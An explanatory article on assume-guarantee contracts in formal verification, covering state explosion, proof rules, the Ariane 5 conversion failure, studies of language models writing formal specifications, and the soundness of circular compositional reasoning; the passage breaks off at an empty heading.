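# Assume-guarantee contracts and the verification of systems from their parts

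## Components, environments and contracts

Engineers build large systems by connecting smaller ones. A car, for example, combines an engine, brakes and dozens of small computers. An assume-guarantee contract specifies one such part. It consists of an assumption, which is a condition on the part's surroundings, and a guarantee, which is a property the part must have whenever the assumption holds. Contracts are used in formal verification, the branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically that a design has a stated property. They are meant to let engineers prove something about a whole system from separate proofs about its parts. This works only under some conditions, and much of the theory is about identifying them.

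### Why whole systems are hard to check

A state of a system is a snapshot of everything in it that can change, such as the values of its variables and the messages in transit. If a system has ten components with 100 possible states each, an engineer who examines the components one at a time has 1,000 states to check. The connected system can have a state for every combination, up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Some of those combinations may never occur, but finding out which ones requires some kind of search, and a computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

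A system of n processes with m states each has mⁿ joint states, and this growth is usually called the state explosion problem. Tripakis (2019) works through some cases in the course slides *Formal System Modeling*. Ten processes of ten states have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states of each process brings the total to just over ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes brings it to 10²⁰, so the number of parts matters more than their size. Data has the same effect, and a program with three 32-bit integers has more than 10²⁸ states from those variables alone.

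State explosion limits model checkers. A model checker takes a model of the system, usually a finite one, and a property in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It searches the model's states exhaustively and either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that violates it. According to *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), plain enumeration may be adequate for systems of about a million states. Compact representations of large sets of states let model checkers handle far larger systems of particular kinds. In the worst case, though, the explosion is unavoidable if a standard conjecture of complexity theory holds.

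Checking the whole system at once is called monolithic verification. Checking each component alone, without considering how the components combine, usually fails because designers typically build a component to meet its requirements in specific surroundings, as Grumberg (2015) points out in lecture slides. For example, a washing machine is not safe at every voltage. Such a component cannot be proved correct in all surroundings, and proving it correct in its actual surroundings brings the rest of the system back into the check. A contract avoids both problems by replacing the actual surroundings with a short description of them.

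### The basic terms

A *component* is a program, device or model that interacts with others and has a specification of its own. The example throughout is a washing machine. A component's *environment* is everything outside it that can affect it, including other components. The washing machine's environment includes the mains supply, the water pipe and the person who loads the drum. The *interface* is the set of inputs and outputs through which a component and its environment interact, which here are the plug, the hoses, the buttons and the door. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) adds that designers often do not know the environment when they build the component, and that the component cannot constrain it, just as the washing machine cannot control the mains voltage.

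A *behaviour* is a sequence of states, for instance empty, filling, washing, draining, spinning, stopped. Some theories instead record the actions between states. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses actions to connect components and states to prove things about them. A property specifies which behaviours are acceptable, and a component satisfies the property if all its behaviours are acceptable.

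Properties come in two basic kinds. A *safety property* has the form "nothing bad happens", and any violation occurs at a definite moment. For example, "the door never opens while there is water in the drum" is violated the moment the door opens with water inside. A *liveness property* has the form "something good eventually happens", and no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it. "Every wash eventually ends" is a liveness property, because a wash that has run for nine hours may still end. Adding a time limit turns it into a safety property, because "every wash ends within three hours" is violated as soon as a wash runs past three hours.

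A *contract* is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee for one component. For the washing machine, A might be "the supply stays between 220 and 240 volts" and G "the door never opens on a full drum". Benveniste and colleagues treat a contract as two sets, the environments that satisfy A and the components that satisfy G in every such environment. The component therefore has no obligations once the assumption fails, so a machine whose door opens on a full drum at 400 volts still satisfies the contract.

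To *refine* a contract is to replace it with one that assumes no more and promises no less. A new washing machine that tolerates 200 to 250 volts and keeps its door shut just as reliably can be used wherever the old one was. The refined contract's set of environments contains the original's, and its set of components is contained in the original's. *Composition* is the connection of components into a system, such as a washing machine plugged into a voltage regulator. The word also refers to computing a single contract for the connected pair, which has its own formulas. To *discharge* an assumption is to prove that the other components, or the outside environment, meet it. If the regulator's output always stays between 220 and 240 volts, the regulator discharges the washing machine's assumption.

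Industry has practical reasons to write assumptions down. In *Contracts for System Design* (2018), Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues identify incomplete descriptions of a part's operating conditions as a recurring cause of costly rework between manufacturers and suppliers. These descriptions may omit failure rates or sources of interference through shared resources. They also reprint a 2008 market survey, which they acknowledge is old, in which 63% of the automotive industry's integration and testing tasks ran late, compared with 30% of its architecture and specification tasks. These figures are consistent with the idea that problems surface when parts are integrated, but they don't show that missing assumptions caused the delays.

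### The one-way rule

The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system which contains the component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The word "true" in the place of A stands for no assumption at all. M₁ ∥ M₂ is the composition of two components, in which they take their shared steps together and their private steps separately. The simplest rule for combining proofs then has two premises and a conclusion:

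- Premise 1: ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩
- Premise 2: ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩
- Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

If M₁ satisfies A, and M₂ satisfies P whenever A holds, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, give the rule for safety properties with the roles of the two components swapped. The proof assumes that A concerns only what is visible at M₁'s interface. Connecting M₁ to M₂ gives M₁ no new behaviour, so by premise 1 every behaviour of the composed system satisfies A. The composed system therefore contains M₂ and satisfies A, so by premise 2 it satisfies P.

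Dardik and Kang's running example, a simplified version of two-phase commit, illustrates the rule. Two-phase commit is the standard way to ensure that when a database transaction involves several machines, such as a transfer between accounts at two banks, either all of them record it or none do. Each machine begins in a working state, then either reports that it is prepared or aborts on its own. A central transaction manager may order the machines to commit once all of them have reported, and it may order them to abort instead. The safety property P is that no machine has aborted while another has committed.

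Let M₁ be the manager and M₂ the group of machines. Let A be the property that no commit order goes out before every machine has reported, and that commit orders and abort orders never both occur. The manager satisfies A because it keeps a list of the reports and can only give orders of the same kind as its first. Now suppose that A holds. If a commit order goes out, every machine has already reported, a machine that has reported can no longer give up on its own, and no abort order ever comes. So no machine aborts, and P holds. If no commit order goes out, no machine commits, and P holds again. The argument does not need the joint states of the manager and the machines.

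The rule is sound because the proof of A uses nothing that M₂ guarantees, even though messages in the protocol go in both directions, with reports to the manager and orders back. If the manager kept to A only on condition that the machines kept to P, each premise would depend on the other. Such circular reasoning is sound only under further conditions.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu show that the rule is sound and complete. Soundness means that it never derives a false conclusion from true premises, as the two-sentence proof established. Completeness means that a suitable A exists whenever the conclusion is true. A full description of M₁ can always serve as that A, but premise 1 is then trivial and premise 2 is the original monolithic problem. The rule saves work only if someone finds an assumption that is much smaller than M₁ and still strong enough for M₂. People have traditionally written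 such assumptions by hand, which Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu call "highly non-trivial", and they develop algorithms that learn them instead.

The rule carries over to other kinds of system. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves it sound and complete for communicating programs. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends it to probabilistic systems whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. Each premise then holds for some range of parameter values, and the conclusion holds where the two ranges overlap. Liveness needs more care than safety, because a component that reaches its goal when it runs alone may never reach it in a larger system if its partner never joins a step that both must take together. The probabilistic rule for general properties therefore covers only fair schedules, roughly those in which no component waits forever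 for its turn.

The argument about the bank machines holds for two of them or two thousand. A model checker that enumerates states can confirm the protocol for three machines, then four, then five, but it can't check every possible number. For systems of unlimited size people turn to proof, often with an *inductive invariant*, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the property in question. It is an example of a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose checking proves a property. Finding an inductive invariant for a large system is hard because the formula has to stay true after every step of every part. Dardik and Kang look for a local invariant for each component under its contract. The local invariants, joined by "and", form an invariant of the whole system. With this method, partly by hand, they verified a protocol used at the database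 company MongoDB that they describe as beyond all existing automatic methods. Their two case studies are encouraging but don't show that the method works in general.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that can check long proofs. A person writes out the proof, usually with help from automated search, and a small trusted core checks every inference. Proof assistants can handle infinitely many states, but they require labour because someone has to come up with the proof.

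### Where the ideas came from

All these formulas derive from the one Tony Hoare, building on Robert Floyd, introduced in 1969. It consists of a precondition, a command, and a postcondition that holds after the command if the precondition held before it. This suits a program that runs alone and then stops. Programs that run side by side can overwrite each other's variables, so in the early 1980s Cliff Jones added rely and guarantee conditions, which state the interference a program must tolerate and the interference it may cause. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published a comparable method in 1981 for processes that communicate by messages. Amir Pnueli had proposed temporal logic in 1977 for programs that never stop, and in 1985 he used it to state assumptions and guarantees about single modules, in much the form of the triples above. Bertrand Meyer brought preconditions and postconditions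 into everyday programming under the name Design by Contract. According to Benveniste and colleagues, work on contracts for physical and continuously running systems grew rapidly in the 2000s, after Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger proposed interface theories.

### World models and submodels

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Joseph Sifakis divided the difficulty of model checking into building a faithful mathematical model of the system and then checking a property on it. State explosion arises in the checking. Building the model becomes the larger worry when it has to cover the system's environment as well as the system itself.

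A *world model* is a formal model of a system's environment, against which one proves the system safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want such proofs for AI systems. They argue that without a world model, one can prove things only about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas the harm people care about lies in the outcomes. Their world model has to predict what would happen in the world as a result of a given output. They use "safety" more broadly than formal methods does, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so some of what they call safety may be liveness in the sense above.

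A *submodel* is a component of a world model, with its own interface and contract. A world model for the controller of an electricity grid might have submodels for the generators, the lines, the weather and customers' demand. The weather submodel could guarantee that wind speed at the turbines changes by no more than some amount in an hour, and the generator submodel could assume it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which approximate models serve as modules of one another, the way scientists approximate a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. This arrangement is closer to refinement, because its models describe the same thing at different levels of detail, while the grid's submodels describe different things.

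Suppose four teams each build one of the grid's four submodels and prove its contract. Applying the one-way rule repeatedly then gives a guarantee about the composed model if the submodels can be ordered so that each one's assumptions follow from the guarantees of those before it. The weather can come first, since nothing in the grid changes the wind. The other three are harder to order because the generators' output depends on demand, demand depends on the price, and the price depends on the generators' output.

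## The Ariane 5 failure and the contracts of program parts

A program that calls a routine, a named piece of code that other code can run, is a simpler case than the grid. The caller supplies an input, and the routine runs and returns a result. Engineers can write a contract for the routine and prove things about the caller and the routine separately. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is the best-known example of what can go wrong when engineers reuse a routine in a new system without checking that its assumption still holds.

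### The flight of 4 June 1996

Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Inquiry Board's report, traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which used gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. It sent these measurements to the main on-board computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two such systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

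Part of that software aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. The alignment code therefore ran for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight, when its results were of no use.

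The code computed a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold whole numbers from −32768 to 32767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias passed the limit. The conversion raised an error, and the unit's specification required its processor to shut down after any error. The standby unit stopped first. The active unit, which ran the same code and measured the same motion, stopped about 0.05 seconds later and sent out a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off the boosters, and the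 self-destruct system fired.

The engineers' analysis had found seven variables at risk of overflow during conversion, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because the computer was supposed to use at most 80% of its capacity and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no justification for this decision in the source code and no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to make it. The project partners had also jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

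### The missing contract

A contract for the conversion routine takes three lines:

```
convert(x: real) returns (y: 16-bit integer)
  requires -32768 <= x <= 32767
  ensures  y == round(x)
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which is the routine's assumption, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition, which is its guarantee. The programmer who writes the calling code has to prove that x is within the limits at every call. The programmer who writes the routine can assume this and has to prove that y is x, rounded. As with the washing machine at 400 volts, if a caller passes in 40,000, which is outside the limits, the routine satisfies its contract whatever happens next.

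Proofs of this kind rest on Hoare's formula of precondition, command and postcondition, which people now usually write {P} C {Q}. It covers only runs in which C finishes, and whether C finishes at all needs a separate proof. These rules cover code that runs straight through, without branches or loops:

- Assignment: {Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}, where Q[e/x] is Q with the expression e in place of x. Whatever should be true of x afterwards has to be true of e beforehand.
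- Sequence: {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} together give {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.
- Consequence: {P′} C {Q′} gives {P} C {Q} if P implies P′ and Q′ implies Q.

Suppose a piece of the alignment code looks like this, with numbers invented for the example and v standing for horizontal velocity:

```
requires 0 <= v <= 400
bias := 75 * v
out  := convert(bias)
ensures  0 <= out <= 30000
```

A verifier, a program that checks such proofs, goes through it as follows:

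1. It takes the precondition as given, so v is at most 400.
2. After the assignment, the bias lies between 0 and 75 × 400, or 30,000.
3. At the call, it has to prove the precondition of `convert`. Since 30,000 is less than 32,767, this succeeds.
4. After the call, it takes the postcondition of `convert` as given. So `out` is the bias, rounded, and lies between 0 and 30,000.

The verifier checks each call without using the body of `convert`. It checks the body once, separately, against the same contract. A program with a hundred calls therefore needs one proof about the body and a hundred small proofs about inputs, and a programmer can rewrite the body without redoing the proofs about inputs. Although the caller and the routine rely on each other, the reasoning isn't circular, because the caller proves the precondition before the routine starts and uses the postcondition only after it ends.

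Now suppose the velocity can be five times as large, so the first line becomes 0 ≤ v ≤ 2000. The bias can then reach 150,000, and step 3 fails. A verifier would report the failure, perhaps with a counterexample like v = 437, which gives a bias of 32,775.

### What a routine leaves alone

The contract above allows `convert` to change unrelated variables. Suppose the program also stores the rocket's current orientation in a variable, calls `convert`, and then uses the orientation. A verifier that uses only the contract must allow for `convert` changing the orientation, so after the call it can no longer use any fact it had proved about the orientation.

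A *frame condition* limits what a routine may change. Listing everything that stays the same would be impractical in a large program, so verification languages have programmers list the variables a routine may modify, and everything else must stay as it was. The verifier checks each write in the body against the list. It also has to establish that two names don't refer to the same place in memory, since otherwise a permitted write to one variable could change another. Frame conditions are enough for a program that runs alone, but programs that share memory also need rely and guarantee conditions.

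### Replacing a routine

A programmer can safely replace a routine without rechecking the code that calls it if the new precondition is the same or weaker and the new postcondition is the same or stronger, which is refinement as defined earlier. This follows from the rule of consequence. Every caller has proved the old precondition P, which implies the new precondition P′. The new routine therefore establishes its postcondition Q′, which implies the old postcondition Q that callers rely on. Q′ has to imply Q only for inputs that P allows, because callers have proved that they pass no others.

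For example, a new version of `convert` might accept any number and return the nearest one that fits in 16 bits. Its precondition is "true", the weakest possible, and it returns the same results on the old inputs, so it can replace the old routine everywhere. On Ariane 5 it would presumably have kept both units running, with a wrong alignment figure that nothing in flight needed. But a version that accepted only numbers up to 20,000 would break the caller above.

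Refinement protects callers when a routine changes. But Ariane 5 reused an unchanged routine in a new rocket, so someone had to prove again, with the new rocket's numbers, that the routine's precondition held.

### What current tools check

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. SPARK is a subset of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, with tools that prove properties of programs written in it. Frama-C analyses C programs with contracts written in ACSL. All three translate a program and its contracts into logical formulas and pass these to automatic solvers. They check preconditions at calls, postconditions at exits, and writes against the frame condition, which Dafny expresses with `modifies`, ACSL with `assigns` and SPARK with `Global`. Programmers usually have to supply loop invariants. A failed check can mean a bug, a missing invariant, or a formula that the solver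 couldn't settle in time.

These tools also check for some errors that no contract covers, such as division by zero or an out-of-bounds array index. SPARK's prover checks numeric conversions as well, so today it would flag the Ariane conversion as unproved unless the surrounding code limited the bias. An engineer convinced that the value can't get that large may still tell the tool to accept the conversion, which would repeat the Ariane team's decision by other means.

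Okumus, Ramic and Kugele (2025) reviewed 288 studies in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* and note that industry has not widely adopted contract-based design despite its well-developed theory.

### Whether a contract would have saved the rocket

The second most cited of those 288 studies is a two-page magazine article about Ariane. *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) calls the crash a reuse specification error. Jézéquel and Meyer argue that the software had worked on Ariane 4 and that it was unacceptable for engineers to reuse it without a precise specification. Meyer's language Eiffel lets programmers write preconditions into the code. The article concludes that such a language and method would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because a quality-assurance team would have checked that every call met the precondition.

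Garlington (1997), a developer of flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagrees in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He begins with Jézéquel and Meyer's sample contract. It takes an integer as input, but the failure occurred during the conversion to an integer, so the program would have crashed before reaching the check. It also sets an upper limit but no lower one, so a large negative bias would pass the check and overflow anyway. These mistakes are easy to fix, but two experts made them after the accident, when they knew what to look for.

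He also argues that the Ariane engineers might never have written the precondition, because they thought the overflow practically impossible. Even if they had, reviewers at the supplier of the inertial unit couldn't have tested it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification, and a different company was responsible for the rocket as a whole. He adds that checking a long list of such conditions by hand takes time from other safety work.

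Some of the disagreement came from how people read the article. Robert Dewar, a self-described strong advocate of Ada, found it entirely reasonable to use Ariane as an argument for complete interfaces, but found the claim that Eiffel would have prevented the crash entirely unconvincing. On the web page that carries Dewar's comment, Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, and that what was necessary was checking a component's specification before reusing it. This claim is weaker than the article's "probably yes", and the inquiry board's findings support it. The board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limitations, and thought that one for the inertial unit would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

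How much a contract would have helped depends on how people used it. Checking it during flight would not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an error and the specification required a shutdown after any error. Checking it in testing would have revealed no violation, since no test ran the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the fault in the code as it was. As documentation, the contract would have helped only a reader who also had the trajectory data, and Garlington's doubts about this use seem fair.

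A machine-checked proof would have done more, because it would have forced someone to write down a velocity limit. Without one in the specification, the verifier could not have proved the precondition. But the verifier would have accepted whatever number they wrote, including the one for Ariane 4. The proof protects the rocket only if that limit becomes an assumption in the contract of the whole inertial unit, and the company that knows the trajectory has to prove that it holds.

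The conversion was only one of several mismatches. The main computer treated whatever it received from the active unit as flight data. The standby unit protected against random hardware faults but not against an error that both units shared. The specification also required the shutdown, so a proof that the software met its specification would have confirmed the shutdown as correct behaviour.

### When AI writes the contract

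Language models now write code, proofs and contracts. A verifier can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but it cannot check whether a contract matches what its author had in mind. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri 2026), only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Its example is a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for a routine that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The contract required every returned element to occur in both arrays and forbade duplicates, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies the contract, because it does not require every common element to be returned.

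Models that can see the code also sometimes copy its bugs into the contract. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong, and asked models to write ACSL contracts from the problem description and the program. A faithful contract should make Frama-C reject a wrong program. Some wrong programs passed, either because the model had copied the bug or because the contract was too weak to expose it. More elaborate prompting did not eliminate these failures.

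*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models could write correct contracts for 581 contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Each contract was run on known correct and incorrect inputs and outputs, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a contract that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models did so on 57.8% and 51.1%, and three open-source models on between 21.5% and 25.5%. Misunderstanding the problems doesn't explain all the failures, since GPT-5.3 Codex correctly solved in Python 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong contract.

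If the postcondition is too weak, a wrong program can pass verification. If the precondition is too strict, the proof excludes some inputs that will occur in use, as the Ariane team's reasoning did informally. A precondition that is too loose, such as one that forgets to require a sorted array, usually causes a correct program to fail verification, which wastes effort but gives no false assurance. Agarwal and colleagues found all three kinds of error.

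In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 27 billion parameters to write contracts in Lean, rewarding those that agreed with test cases. This raised its success rate within four attempts from 14.3% to 84.3%. A contract counted as a success if it passed the tests and other language models accepted it, so it could still be wrong. Each problem in their reference set had two versions of the postcondition, one for proofs and one that a computer can run. Attempts to prove that the versions agreed exposed mistakes in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed the tests and the judging models. Experts then reviewed 300 problems by hand and found errors in 21. In nine of these, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, which a proof of their agreement can't reveal.

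A second model reviewing contracts catches some errors. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own contracts, it approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspected that a judge who has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in the contract. In their method, *claimcheck*, one model translates the contract into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the two English texts. They tested it on Dafny contracts, including 182 deliberate mismatches, such as a contract for removing an array's first element that actually describes removing the last. All 182 passed verification, as the benchmark required. The method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly disputed about 8% of the faithful contracts. Averaged over both kinds, it was right 93.1% of the time, against 84.0% for a single model shown the contract and the requirement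 together. These were textbook programs with planted defects, and real misunderstandings may be harder to spot.

Another approach is to ask the user. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For example, if the program should return the shared elements of two lists, a user who rejects [2, 2] as the output for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] has settled that duplicates should be removed. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. The tasks came from benchmarks, and Lahiri lists scaling beyond benchmarks as an open problem.

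## Two programs that copy each other and the soundness of circular reasoning

A caller and a routine take turns, so each can rely on the other without any circularity. Programs that run side by side don't take turns. Their contracts often refer to each other, so that the first program keeps its promise if the second does, and the second keeps its promise if the first does. Whether such contracts add up to a proof depends on what the programs promise. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, show this with two programs of one line each:

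```
program C                   program D
output c, initially 0       output d, initially 0
input  d                    input  c
repeat forever: c := d      repeat forever: d := c
```

Program C can read d but can't change it, and program D can read c but can't change it.

### Always 0 and eventually 1

C's contract guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0. D's contract guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is always 0. Each program satisfies its contract because it writes only what it reads from the other's variable. Together they copy zeros back and forth forever, so both guarantees hold without any remaining assumptions.

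The circular argument fails if "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1", meaning that the variable becomes 1 at some point and stays there. C still satisfies its contract, since if d becomes 1 and stays there, C will copy the 1. D satisfies its contract for the same reason, and each guarantee is again the other's assumption. But the programs still copy zeros forever, so neither variable ever becomes 1.

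The proof for "always 0" is by contradiction. Suppose c or d is nonzero at some moment, and consider the first such moment. Both variables were 0 until then, so neither program's assumption had failed. Whichever program wrote the nonzero value therefore broke its guarantee before its assumption failed, which its contract rules out. So neither variable is ever nonzero. This is induction over time, because both guarantees hold at the start, and if both have held up to some step, both hold at the next. The proof doesn't depend on copying, so it covers any two programs that satisfy these contracts.

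The same argument fails for "eventually 1". If c is still 0 at step 1,000, the promise isn't broken, because c might become 1 at step 1,001. The same is true at every later step. The promise can fail only over the whole infinite run, so neither program breaks it first. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission". "Always 0" is a safety property and "eventually 1" is a liveness property.

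The circular argument becomes sound again if the contracts set a deadline, but then the programs no longer satisfy them. Suppose C must produce a 1 by step 10, assuming that D does too. After nine steps of zeros, D could still meet its deadline, so C's assumption has not failed. C therefore has to produce a 1 at step 10, but it can't, because it has only zeros to copy.

### The guarantee lasts one step longer

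The induction depends on how one reads a contract. Abadi and Lamport require the guarantee to last at least one step longer than the assumption. For every n, if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee must hold for the first n+1. If the assumption holds forever, so must the guarantee. When n = 0, the guarantee must hold in the first state whatever the environment does, and this is the base case of the induction.

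Two weaker readings look almost the same. Under plain implication, if the assumption holds throughout a run, so does the guarantee. Under the "as long as" reading, if the assumption holds for the first n states, so does the guarantee. The table applies all three readings to C's contract about zeros.

| Run | Plain implication | As long as | One step longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| d becomes 1 at state 5, c at state 6 | allowed | allowed | not allowed before state 6, so allowed |
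| d and c both become 1 at state 5 | allowed | allowed | not allowed |
| c becomes 1 at state 5, d at state 9 | allowed | not allowed | not allowed |

The second row shows why plain implication is too weak. When both variables jump to 1 at once, both assumptions are false, so the run satisfies both contracts while violating both guarantees. The "as long as" reading has the same gap, so it supports circular proofs only in models where no single step can break the guarantees of two components, for example because only one component moves at a time.

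Abadi and Lamport argue that the stronger reading admits the same implementations as plain implication. To use the extra freedom of plain implication, a program would have to break its promise first and rely on its environment to break the assumption later. It can't ensure that this will happen because it doesn't control its environment. The stronger reading also gives simpler rules for composition.

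### The Composition Theorem

Abadi and Lamport's Composition Theorem extends the argument to any number of components and to guarantees that include liveness. It uses the safety part of a property, which is the strongest safety property that the property implies. The safety part of "c is always 0" is the property itself. The safety part of "c is eventually 1" rules out nothing, because any finite run can be extended to one that satisfies the property.

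Suppose that each component has its own contract, and that someone wants to prove a contract for the composed system with assumption A and guarantee G. The theorem asks for three proofs:

1. The safety part of A and the safety parts of all the components' guarantees together imply every component's assumption.
2. The safety parts of the components' guarantees imply the safety part of G for as long as A holds and for one step after it fails.
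3. A and the full guarantees, including their liveness parts, imply G.

Each of the three is an ordinary statement about a closed system made up of the guarantees and the outside environment. It involves no contract, so existing methods can handle it.

For the copying programs A is "true", because nothing outside affects them. With "always 0" all three proofs are immediate. With "eventually 1" the first proof fails, because the safety parts are empty and so don't imply that d becomes 1. In practice, the assumptions have to be safety properties. If a component needs its environment to keep doing something, its guarantee can include that condition, as in "if the receiver keeps acknowledging values, the queue keeps delivering them".

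The paper's larger example connects two queues, each of which stores up to N values and passes them on in order. In series they behave like one queue of 2N+1 values, where the extra value is the one in transit between them. Without a further assumption, this claim is false in Abadi and Lamport's model, where components take separate steps. The first queue might send a value at the same moment that the outside receiver acknowledges another. This violates the second queue's assumption about its surroundings, so the second queue may then do anything, even though the outside environment has behaved correctly. The claim can be proved by assuming that different components never change their outputs at the same time.

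A shorter list of hypotheses is tempting, and it leads into a trap. Take two programs that compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. A more detailed version of the first program copies b into a private variable and subtracts it in a separate step. It behaves like the original only if b doesn't change while a is larger. The second program ensures this, and it needs the mirror-image assumption about a. One would like to argue as follows:

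- The first detailed program, given A₁, satisfies G₁.
- The second detailed program, given A₂, satisfies G₂.
- G₁ and G₂ together imply A₁ and A₂.
- So the two detailed programs together satisfy G₁ and G₂.

If all four formulas are "false", a property that no run has, then all three premises hold, because "false" implies anything. The conclusion is that the two programs together satisfy "false", which would mean that they have no runs at all. Abadi and Lamport avoid this by adding the hypothesis that each program satisfies its guarantee for at least one step after its assumption fails. The assumption "false" has failed before the run begins, so each program would have to satisfy "false" in its first state, which is impossible.

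Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy's 1981 paper with the first theorem of this kind, which covered only safety properties. They had applied their own Composition Theorem only to toy examples. They thought a companion theorem, which covers components built for one known system, would be enough for most practical work. Lamport and Robert Kurshan had already used that theorem to verify a multiplier circuit.

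### What a compositional circular rule cannot do

In the notation of the one-way rule, circular reasoning without any reference to time looks like this:

- Premise 1: ⟨P₂⟩ M₁ ⟨P₁⟩
- Premise 2: ⟨P₁⟩ M₂ ⟨P₂⟩
- Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P₁ and P₂⟩

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* gives a counterexample in which both components can do anything, and P₁ and P₂ are the same property P, which some runs violate. Each premise then amounts to "if P, then P", which always holds, but the conclusion that every run satisfies P is false.

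A sound circular rule therefore needs a side condition, an extra requirement that excludes such cases. The one-step-longer reading can serve as one. Another, for a class of clocked circuits, is that no two components write to the same variable. Ideally, the side condition would hold whenever the premises and conclusion are true, and Maier calls such a rule complete. A rule whose side condition is the conclusion itself is complete but useless, so he also asks that the rule be compositional. In a compositional rule, no premise mentions both components together, and the side condition can be checked with a fixed number of questions, each about a single component and with finitely many possible answers, such as "Which variables does M₁ write to?"

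He proved that no circular rule is sound, complete and compositional at once. The proof needs an infinite family of components in which any two different members have little in common, such as the following machines. Machine number i ticks, and after exactly i ticks it may switch to ringing a bell, after which it only rings. It may also tick forever. If machines 5 and 7 are connected so that they take every step together, they never ring, because only machine 5 can switch after five ticks and only machine 7 can switch after seven. Two copies of machine 5 connected in the same way can ring, because both can switch after five ticks.

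Let P₁ and P₂ both be "the bell never rings". The premises hold for every pair of machines, since each amounts to "if the bell never rings, the bell never rings". The conclusion is true when the machines' numbers differ and false when they are equal, so a sound and complete side condition would have to accept pairs with different numbers and reject pairs with equal ones. Suppose the side condition consists of ten yes-or-no questions about each machine. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so among 1,025 machines at least two, say 5 and 7, give the same answers. The side condition can't distinguish the pair (5, 7) from the pair (5, 5), so it accepts both or rejects both, and is wrong about one of them. The same argument applies to any finite number of questions, given enough machines.

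The theorem covers the usual models of safety and temporal properties, and Maier shows that it applies to a rule based on the one-step-longer reading. So when a compositional circular rule fails to prove something, the system may still be correct. Maier thinks the compositional rules are the better choice for model checkers, which state explosion affects most. He would consider a complete rule for proofs by hand, though he knew of no data on anyone using one.

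### Helper properties

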